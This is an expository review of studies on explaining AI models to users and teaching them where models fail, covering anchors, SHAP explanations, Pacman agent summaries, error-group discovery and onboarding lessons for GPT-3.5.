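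The method builds a rule one condition at a time. For example, the classifier recommends the programme for a 75-year-old with high blood pressure who lives with his wife and has no earlier admission. With no conditions, the rule would predict "recommend" for everyone and be right half the time. Adding "over 70" raises this to 87.5%, more than any other single condition would. Adding "high blood pressure" raises it to 100%, so the method stops. The finished anchor covers a quarter of all patients, and the doctor knows it gives her no information about the rest. An anchor therefore falls between a local and a global explanation. If she collected anchors for enough patients, she would end up with the four rules of the decision set.

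Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use these rules to predict a model's answers to new cases. People who saw anchors predicted with higher precision and much less effort than people who saw LIME's weights or no explanation. An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), distinguishes precision, which is how often people's predictions are right, from coverage, which is how often people think they can predict the model. A person who predicts only when an anchor applies can have very high precision and low coverage.

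This may explain why Hase and Bansal, who made students predict every case, found no significant benefit from the same kind of rule. The doctor with one anchor is always right about the quarter of her patients it covers. If she also has to predict the rest, and assumes the classifier won't recommend the programme to any of them, she is right about 75% of all patients. With the one-rule summary, "over 70", she would be right about 87.5%, but she could never be sure about any one patient. The summary is more useful if she has to guess about every patient, but the anchor is more useful if she can check the patients it doesn't cover.

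### Building a general picture from single cases

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested what people make of many local explanations when nobody summarises them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they put participants in the position of a private lender on a loan website. A model made of 100 decision trees estimated the risk that each borrower would default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with colours showing how far each entry had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers calculated these contributions with SHAP, a widely used method that makes them add up exactly:

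estimated risk = 32% (the average) + sum of the contributions.

For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 points. Participants could load new sets of 16 requests, sort them, and enter a made-up borrower to see the estimate change.

The study tested for the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a bias in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists first found it with everyday devices such as bicycles. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. Forty people recruited through a university did this with a researcher present, and 107 did it alone online.

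| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the estimates | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better. On the test that followed, most questions asked for the model's estimate for a new borrower, to within a fifth of the scale. People answered about 2.7 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought. Once they saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

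People who thought aloud gave some idea of what went wrong. They noticed that features interacted but misjudged how much, and they remembered fragments such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" without noticing that another feature also mattered. Interactions like these are hard to judge. In the readmission classifier, living alone decides the recommendation for a patient over 70 with no other risk factor but makes no difference if he also has high blood pressure, so a colour in one row of a table is a poor guide to the next row. Some participants asked for groups of similar cases in which the features had consistent effects, which is roughly what MUSE provides.

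Nobody in the study received a summary, so it doesn't show that one would have worked better. Nobody took the test without explanations either, so participants' small advantage over guessing may have come from common sense about loans.

### Showing the right moments of a game

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared the two kinds of explanation using agents that played Pacman. They trained three agents. One played for the normal score, one got rewards only for eating power pills (which let Pacman eat the ghosts), and one got a large penalty when a ghost caught it.

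Their global explanation was a short video of five scenes. An agent of this type estimates the future reward of every possible move. The researchers' program looked for moments when these estimates differed greatly between moves, so that the choice mattered, and avoided scenes that were too alike. The comparison group saw five scenes picked at random from the agent's play. For half of the people in each group, the researchers added a local explanation to the video: a saliency map, which is a green overlay showing which parts of the screen influenced the agent's move. They had no group with only local explanations, because explaining a single move requires choosing which move to explain, and that choice is already a kind of summary.

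The 133 participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, with points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play for them.

| Scenes | Saliency map | Score for choosing objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
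| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw only random scenes picked the better agent about as often as they would have by guessing, which is half the time. Selecting important scenes significantly improved the object scores, with or without the maps. It also improved people's choice of agent, but that gain was significant only without the maps. The maps themselves made no statistically significant difference. Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps, and some people in pilot tests misread the maps. They thought an agent whose attention was spread over the screen was considering more information, when it hadn't learned what to look at.

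The maps may still add information that the scenes can't. People who saw the important scenes with maps described the agents' strategies slightly better than people who saw the scenes without maps (2.13 points against 1.50), mainly because they noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the selected scenes but replaces the maps with a breakdown of the reward the agent expects from each move, which reflects the agent's calculation more faithfully.

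Choosing scenes by the agent's own estimates can miss its errors. If an agent hasn't learned that a corner is dangerous, its estimates there will hardly differ between moves, and the program will leave the scene out. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment on updates to a ball-collecting agent, people rejected more of the harmful updates when they watched the board where the two versions' scores differed most, a board chosen using the agents' results rather than their estimates.

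### Looking for a recommender's mistakes

Only one of these comparisons, *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021), asked people to find a system's errors. It used a tool that recommends computer science papers, scoring each one with a weighted sum of the words it contains. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to a user's feed, and the local explanation listed the two to four terms that counted most for one paper.

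In an exploratory study, 30 researchers built their own feeds. Those with both local and global explanations were more confident that they could explain how the system should change than those with only one type, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Nine participants forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, and only one didn't use the global explanation.

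A second study tested 30 other researchers on two kinds of error, using ready-made feeds. Participants saw six recommended papers, half of them irrelevant, and judged which were relevant. They then predicted how the system would rank three new papers. All three were relevant, but the system would wrongly put one last. Accuracy didn't differ significantly whether participants saw local explanations, global explanations or both.

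Speed differed on only one feed, about misinformation on social media. People with only the global list ranked the three papers faster than people with both explanations, and people with both were slowest at judging relevance. Each group had only seven or eight people, the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and no kind of explanation looked better in a follow-up with a time limit.

A summary makes a wrong rule easier to see than a missing one, as the two feeds illustrate. The misinformation feed had learned to favour papers about the coronavirus, so it missed papers about other misinformation. Its global list included "covid", and anyone could see that the term didn't belong. The other feed, on educational technology for diverse users, had learned mostly from papers about ethnicity, so it missed papers about gender. Its list contained reasonable terms such as "cultural", and to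 spot the problem a reader had to notice that terms about gender were absent.

Radensky and colleagues think researchers can judge a paper from its title well enough without any explanation. If so, explanations had little room to improve performance on the first task, and they might help more with recommendations that are harder to check.

### What the model decides and where it is wrong

A global explanation usually summarizes the model's decisions, so the user still has to work out which of them are wrong. Some summaries make this easy. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors showed that a model answering questions about a photograph of a dog would answer "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What", including one about the floor. Another showed that a model predicting rearrest relied on a person being male and black, which a reader can object to without any data on rearrests.

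Users cannot find other errors by reading the rules. Suppose the readmission classifier is usually wrong about patients over 70 whose relatives look after them at home, because it recommends the programme to patients who would have stayed well without it. The four rules describe its decisions perfectly but do not mention relatives.

A summary of errors would instead describe the cases the model gets wrong, for example "it is unreliable for patients over 70 with family care". This could be much shorter than a summary of decisions, but it is harder to produce because a developer needs the true outcomes for many cases to find the errors, and has to collect them again when the patient population changes. To measure a decision summary's fidelity, she needs only the model's answers.

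A developer could use the same rule-finding methods to predict whether the model is right instead of what it will answer, but fidelity would be a poor guide to how useful the resulting summary is. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000. The summary "it is always right" matches the facts for 950 of them. If the developer finds a group of 50 patients that contains 30 of the errors, the summary "it is wrong about this group and right about everyone else" matches for 960, so its fidelity is only one percentage point higher. But a doctor who is right for 85% of that group on her own could use the second summary to override the classifier there, which would raise the team's accuracy from 95% to 97.25%.

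## Can people be taught where an AI fails?

The doctor who overrode the classifier on one group of 50 patients could do so only because someone had found that group and described it to her. To do this for a real system, someone has to find groups of cases where the AI makes many errors, describe each group in words, teach users the descriptions, and test whether users can apply them.

### Finding the groups

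Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, looked for groups of errors in software that captions photos. One part of the software lists the objects and actions it detects in a photo. A second turns those words into 500 possible captions without using the photo, and a third picks the caption that fits best. Crowd workers judged 57.8% of 1,000 captions to be satisfactory descriptions for a visually impaired person.

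That average hid large differences between topics. The researchers sorted the photos into 30 topics by the objects in them, and the captions were satisfactory for 80% of baseball photos, 59% of kitchen photos and all the vegetable photos. For each topic, they then trained a decision tree to predict which captions people would find satisfactory. Each path through a tree is a short rule. In kitchen photos, captions often failed when someone was standing, because people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. When the software classified a photo as baseball and also detected a kite, the caption was usually wrong.

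A single tree for all the photos was right 59.7% of the time, hardly better than always predicting a satisfactory caption. Separate trees for each topic were right 75.6% of the time. Much of the improvement came from knowing the topic. In the ten topics the paper lists, always predicting the topic's more common result would be right about 71% of the time on average, and the trees were right about 81%. A topic had only 33 photos on average, so a rule about kites may be based on only a few examples.

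Nushi and colleagues wrote mainly for the people who build such systems, and they did not test whether users could learn the rules. A rule helps a user only if she can tell whether it applies. A blind person who hears a caption, for example, can't tell whether someone in the photo is standing. Another tree showed that captions were more likely to fail when the software had low confidence in the words it had used. The user can't check that confidence either, but a program can, and it could warn her.

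Developers can also ask people who have seen the failures. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) introduces Deblinder, a tool that helps developers combine hundreds or thousands of short descriptions of how a model failed. These reports cover only errors someone noticed, and they don't count similar cases the model got right. A developer who receives 40 reports of failures involving kitchens still has to test the model on more kitchens to learn whether it fails there unusually often.

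### Which groups are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group is worth a user's attention:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the errors, and one with a high error ratio gives few false alarms. As before, the readmission classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 patients. The doctor is right 85% of the time on her own and 95% of the time if she accepts every answer.

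| Group | Patients | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio | Accuracy if she overrides the AI on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 with family care | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.5 | 97.25% |
| Everyone over 70 | 400 | 45 | 90% | 0.13 | 93.5% |
| Over 90 with family care | 5 | 5 | 10% | No right answers | 95.4% |

A warning about everyone over 70 covers nearly all the AI's errors, but a doctor who acts on it does worse than one who never heard it. The warning about patients over 90 is never wrong but rarely applies.

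The second row goes wrong because the doctor also makes mistakes. If she is right with probability *h*, overriding a group pays only when

error ratio > (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*.

For this doctor the threshold is about 0.18, and everyone over 70 falls below it. The number of extra right answers she gets from a pattern is

all errors × coverage × (*h* − (1 − *h*) ÷ error ratio),

which for the first row is 50 × 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.1), or 22.5. Stringham and colleagues don't derive these formulas, but they do say that the acceptable error ratio depends on the setting. A group where the model is wrong once in four times might not be worth mentioning for trivia, but would be in medicine.

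For their own analysis they required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. They then checked whether real language models had such groups, using existing human labels for two sets of questions. One was MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions labeled by subject, and the other was a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labeled by the skill each one required.

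GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, passed the threshold for a weak subject in all five of the MMLU mathematics subjects, so a user could simply remember not to trust it with exam mathematics. Two of the health subjects also passed it, and they covered 36.7% of the errors. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

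So teachable groups exist, but in three of these four comparisons most of the errors fall outside them. Those errors might follow patterns that the labels don't capture, such as the wording of a question, or no pattern at all. The researchers also excluded one skill on which accuracy was 0%, because such an extreme value would have skewed the analysis, though a skill that a model always gets wrong would be the easiest to teach people about.

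### Putting the groups into words

Most collections of questions don't come with useful labels, so developers need a way to find and describe the groups automatically. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that does this.

Some people first do the task alone and others do it with the AI, which shows when people choose to use its answers. The program then represents each case as a point in space, so that similar images or texts lie close together. It searches for a region where one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would give better results than what people already do. A language model reads 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description of the region. The program looks for a case outside the region that fits the description and a case inside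 that doesn't, and the language model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second.

In the researchers' example, a region contained photos of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a photo of a busy city street at night, the revised description included light traffic.

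The search accounts for what users already know, which coverage and error ratio leave out. If an AI fails on blank images and everyone already ignores it there, a lesson about blank images won't help, however many errors it covers.

The evidence that the program finds the right regions is weaker. The researchers tested it on simulated AIs and people whose strengths and weaknesses they had set, such as an AI that was good at daytime photos and bad at highways. They scored how well the regions the program found matched the real ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.02 on road photos, 0.07 on everyday photos and 0.17 on exam questions. Three rival methods scored no higher than 0.11.

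Stringham and colleagues tested such methods on the weak subjects and skills they had already identified. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched the known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The researchers judged that a description rated 4 was usually detailed enough to teach. One rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead, and one rated 2 was useless. The table gives the average rating of the best match for each known weakness.

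| Method | GPT-4o, school mathematics | GPT-3.5, school mathematics | GPT-3.5, exam mathematics | GPT-3.5, exam health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they share | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Ask GPT-4o to contrast wrong answers with right ones | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| The program from Mozannar and colleagues | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Group similar cases with a "mapper graph", then describe each group | – | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

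The simplest method was the most dependable, but even its descriptions were usually rated below 4. No method produced a description of the virology weakness that was rated 4. One description said that the questions required "understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which a user would also apply to many questions about genetics or nutrition.

The task was easier than a developer's would be, because the researchers gave each method the number of weaknesses to look for. The researchers also had no automatic way to judge a method's whole list, including any descriptions of weaknesses that didn't exist.

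### Telling users while they work

A *behaviour description* tells the user how an AI performs on a particular group of cases, for instance that it is 20% accurate on reviews like this one. Users don't have to remember the description if it appears next to the cases it applies to. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions shown this way with 225 people on Mechanical Turk. The researchers advise developers to write descriptions that are simple, that users can act on, and that concern common or serious errors.

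Each participant classified 30 items without an AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its behaviour. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared with those ten items. The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

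| Task | Weak groups | Effect of the AI with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | More accurate than people alone, less accurate than the AI alone |
| Classify satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identify birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | More accurate than people alone and the AI alone |

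People who had the AI and the descriptions outperformed people without an AI by a statistically significant margin on the reviews and the birds. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions on any of the three tasks, and this second comparison is the one that isolates the effect of the descriptions. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

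Descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without an AI, but those who saw its advice without a warning made mistakes by following it. People who saw the warning did about as well as people with no AI. The descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the other five weak groups.

The hotel reviews show that it can be hard to act on a warning. A review is either real or fake, so someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the two weak groups would have been right on 26 of the 30, or 87%. But people with descriptions still scored below the AI's own 73%. They may not have thought of reversing the answer, or may have been reluctant to call a review fake only because the AI had called it real. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not make clear enough what to do.

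They also suggest that descriptions made people more willing to rely on the AI for ordinary items, because its errors now seemed confined to a few known groups. This is plausible and would be a benefit. On ordinary items, both groups with the AI were more accurate than people without it, but the researchers report no significant difference between those who saw descriptions and those who didn't. The two groups' ratings of the AI's helpfulness and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly either.

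Some people worked out the pattern without being given a description of it. One participant in the bird task who saw only the AI's answers noticed that it was good at identifying the main kind of bird but bad at the subtype, which was how both weak groups arose.

### Lessons before the work starts

Showing a description of the AI's weaknesses next to each case requires software that recognises which cases belong to a group the AI handles poorly. Another approach is to teach users beforehand, which researchers call *onboarding*. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, crowd workers wrote their own lessons, and the half who correctly described the AI's errors later performed significantly better than the rest. The lessons may have caused the difference, or more careful workers may have both found the pattern and made better decisions.

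In the 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues had the program write the descriptions so that users wouldn't have to find the pattern themselves. Everyone who worked with the AI first saw a card with facts about it, including its average accuracy and its accuracy on certain types of case. Some participants then took a lesson on each region. In each lesson, they did an example with the AI's answer available and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the example's region, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and advice to use or ignore the AI. They could also look through more examples. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

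The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image detector. In the other, they answered MMLU exam questions with GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation.

| What participants had | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
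| The AI, with the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The AI, the card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The AI, the card and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The AI, the card, lessons and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| *The AI without a person* | *79.0%* | *72.9%* |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by about 5 points, and this was the only significant improvement in either task. People who took the lessons also used the AI's answers more often, on 25.5% of photos compared with 16.5%.

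The traffic-light result doesn't show that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. That was not significantly better than the group with only the card, but it was only 2.2 points below the group with full lessons, about the size of gap that chance could produce with this many people. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit.

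The card makes the test stricter than it looks, because it gave the comparison group a simple summary of where the AI failed. On the traffic-light task, it listed the detector's accuracy as 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights, 86% on photos with none and 62% on photos with one to four. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to such a summary, and it might underestimate the value of telling users about failures at all. However, users can't apply this summary directly, because they would have to know how many traffic lights are in the photo.

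The lessons had no effect on how participants did on the exam questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain by overriding it, and that its explanations already signaled uncertainty, sometimes with a statement that the question could not be answered. Each participant also answered only 15 questions in each condition, so a lesson about a tenth of all questions would have applied to one or two of them.

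Advice on each exam question seems to have hurt performance. People who got the advice without lessons scored about 5 points lower and took 6 seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Measuring whether users learned

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons about GPT-3.5 had worked but that accuracy was the wrong way to detect it, since users may know that the model is bad at a subject and still have no better answer of their own. They therefore repeated the exam-question study without requiring participants to answer the questions. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. Participants then took lessons based on the same descriptions as in the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again.

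After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect that would be very unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. Some people still scored only 25% after the lessons.

The design leaves several other explanations open. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without lessons, so part of the improvement might come from having thought about the questions before. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own contacts. They may have tried harder than most users would, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers first tried an online recruitment site, but even after rewriting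 the instructions, they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task.

The scoring also favoured the lessons. For five questions in each set, the right response was to recognise that no lesson applied. Nobody could do this before seeing the lessons, so everyone got these questions wrong at first. Afterwards, people got 63% of them right. If these five were among the 20 questions, as the totals in the paper imply, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, as much as the overall gain. Recognising that a lesson doesn't apply is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting an AI's errors.

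Results by subject give a better idea of what people learned:

| Subject | Score before lessons | Score after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Computer science (high school) | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics (high school) | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

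Scores rose in ten categories, including the one for questions that matched no description. The lessons had mentioned nearly all the subjects where scores rose and none of the four where they fell. Stringham and colleagues think people stretched the descriptions to cover those four. One lesson said that GPT-3.5 did well on questions related to sociology, and people seem to have applied it to moral scenarios, where they expected failures on 16 questions before the lessons and 3 afterwards. Another said the model did badly on questions involving calculation, and people applied it to statistics and machine learning.

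The lessons created these over-generalised mental models. People who apply a warning too broadly override correct answers, while people who apply a reassurance too broadly accept wrong ones, which usually does more harm. So if lessons have to be imprecise, describing the AI's weaknesses is safer than describing its strengths. Showing people examples that a description does not cover might also help, much as the 2023 program used photos from outside a region to make its wording more precise.

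### Users with nothing better to turn to

Even if people learned where GPT-3.5 was weak, they might not be able to use that knowledge to get more answers right. Participants in the 2023 study got 53% of the exam questions right without help. Someone with that accuracy would benefit from overriding the AI only in groups of questions with an error ratio above about 0.9, where the AI is right less often than she is. In a group that just passes the threshold of 0.5, the AI is right two thirds of the time. If she followed a guideline not to use the AI for that group, and was no more accurate there than her average, her accuracy on those questions would fall from 67% to 53%.

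Whoever writes the lessons therefore needs to know how good both the users and the AI are at the task. The 2023 program accounts for this by comparing the AI's results with people's and telling users to ignore the AI only where people do better.

People who are very good at a task may not need lessons either. In the satellite study, participants were right about 90% of the time on their own, and they corrected the AI's errors in the groups where it was weak without any description. Lessons can help most with cases like the woodpeckers, where people can judge correctly but go along with the AI unless someone warns them.

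Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help users who know they shouldn't rely on a language model but can't do the task themselves. These users need a third option, such as asking a colleague, checking a reference book or leaving the question unanswered. The people in the speech translation study, for example, could send a doubtful sentence to a professional. When such a fallback takes time or money, knowing which answers to doubt is useful even to someone who can't correct any of them.

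### When the lessons go out of date

Lessons about a model's weaknesses can help users while those weaknesses remain unfixed. Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why developers often can't fix them. A fix may require a lot of new training data, and examples of the right kind can be hard to find. Practitioners have also told researchers that fixing one problem sometimes made a model fail in unrelated ways, and some avoid updates for that reason.

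But lessons apply to one version of a model and can quickly go out of date. In Stringham and colleagues' figures for school mathematics, GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5 and GPT-4o had one. At least four of the five warnings that a GPT-3.5 user might have learned would therefore no longer meet the same standard, and a user who still followed them would avoid the model for problems it could now solve. Cabrera and colleagues propose sending out new descriptions with every update. That is easier when the descriptions appear next to each case, because software can replace them, whereas a user who has memorised a lesson has to unlearn it.

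Developers also have to find the weak groups again after every update, and this gets harder as models improve. To collect 50 errors, a developer needs about 1,000 cases with known answers if the model is right 95% of the time, and about 5,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

The groups she finds will also be less useful to most people. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of all cases but on 10% of the cases in one group (an error ratio of 0.11). A user would gain by overriding it on that group only if she were right on more than 90% of those cases. For anyone else, the most useful lesson about such a group is to check the AI's answers against another source.
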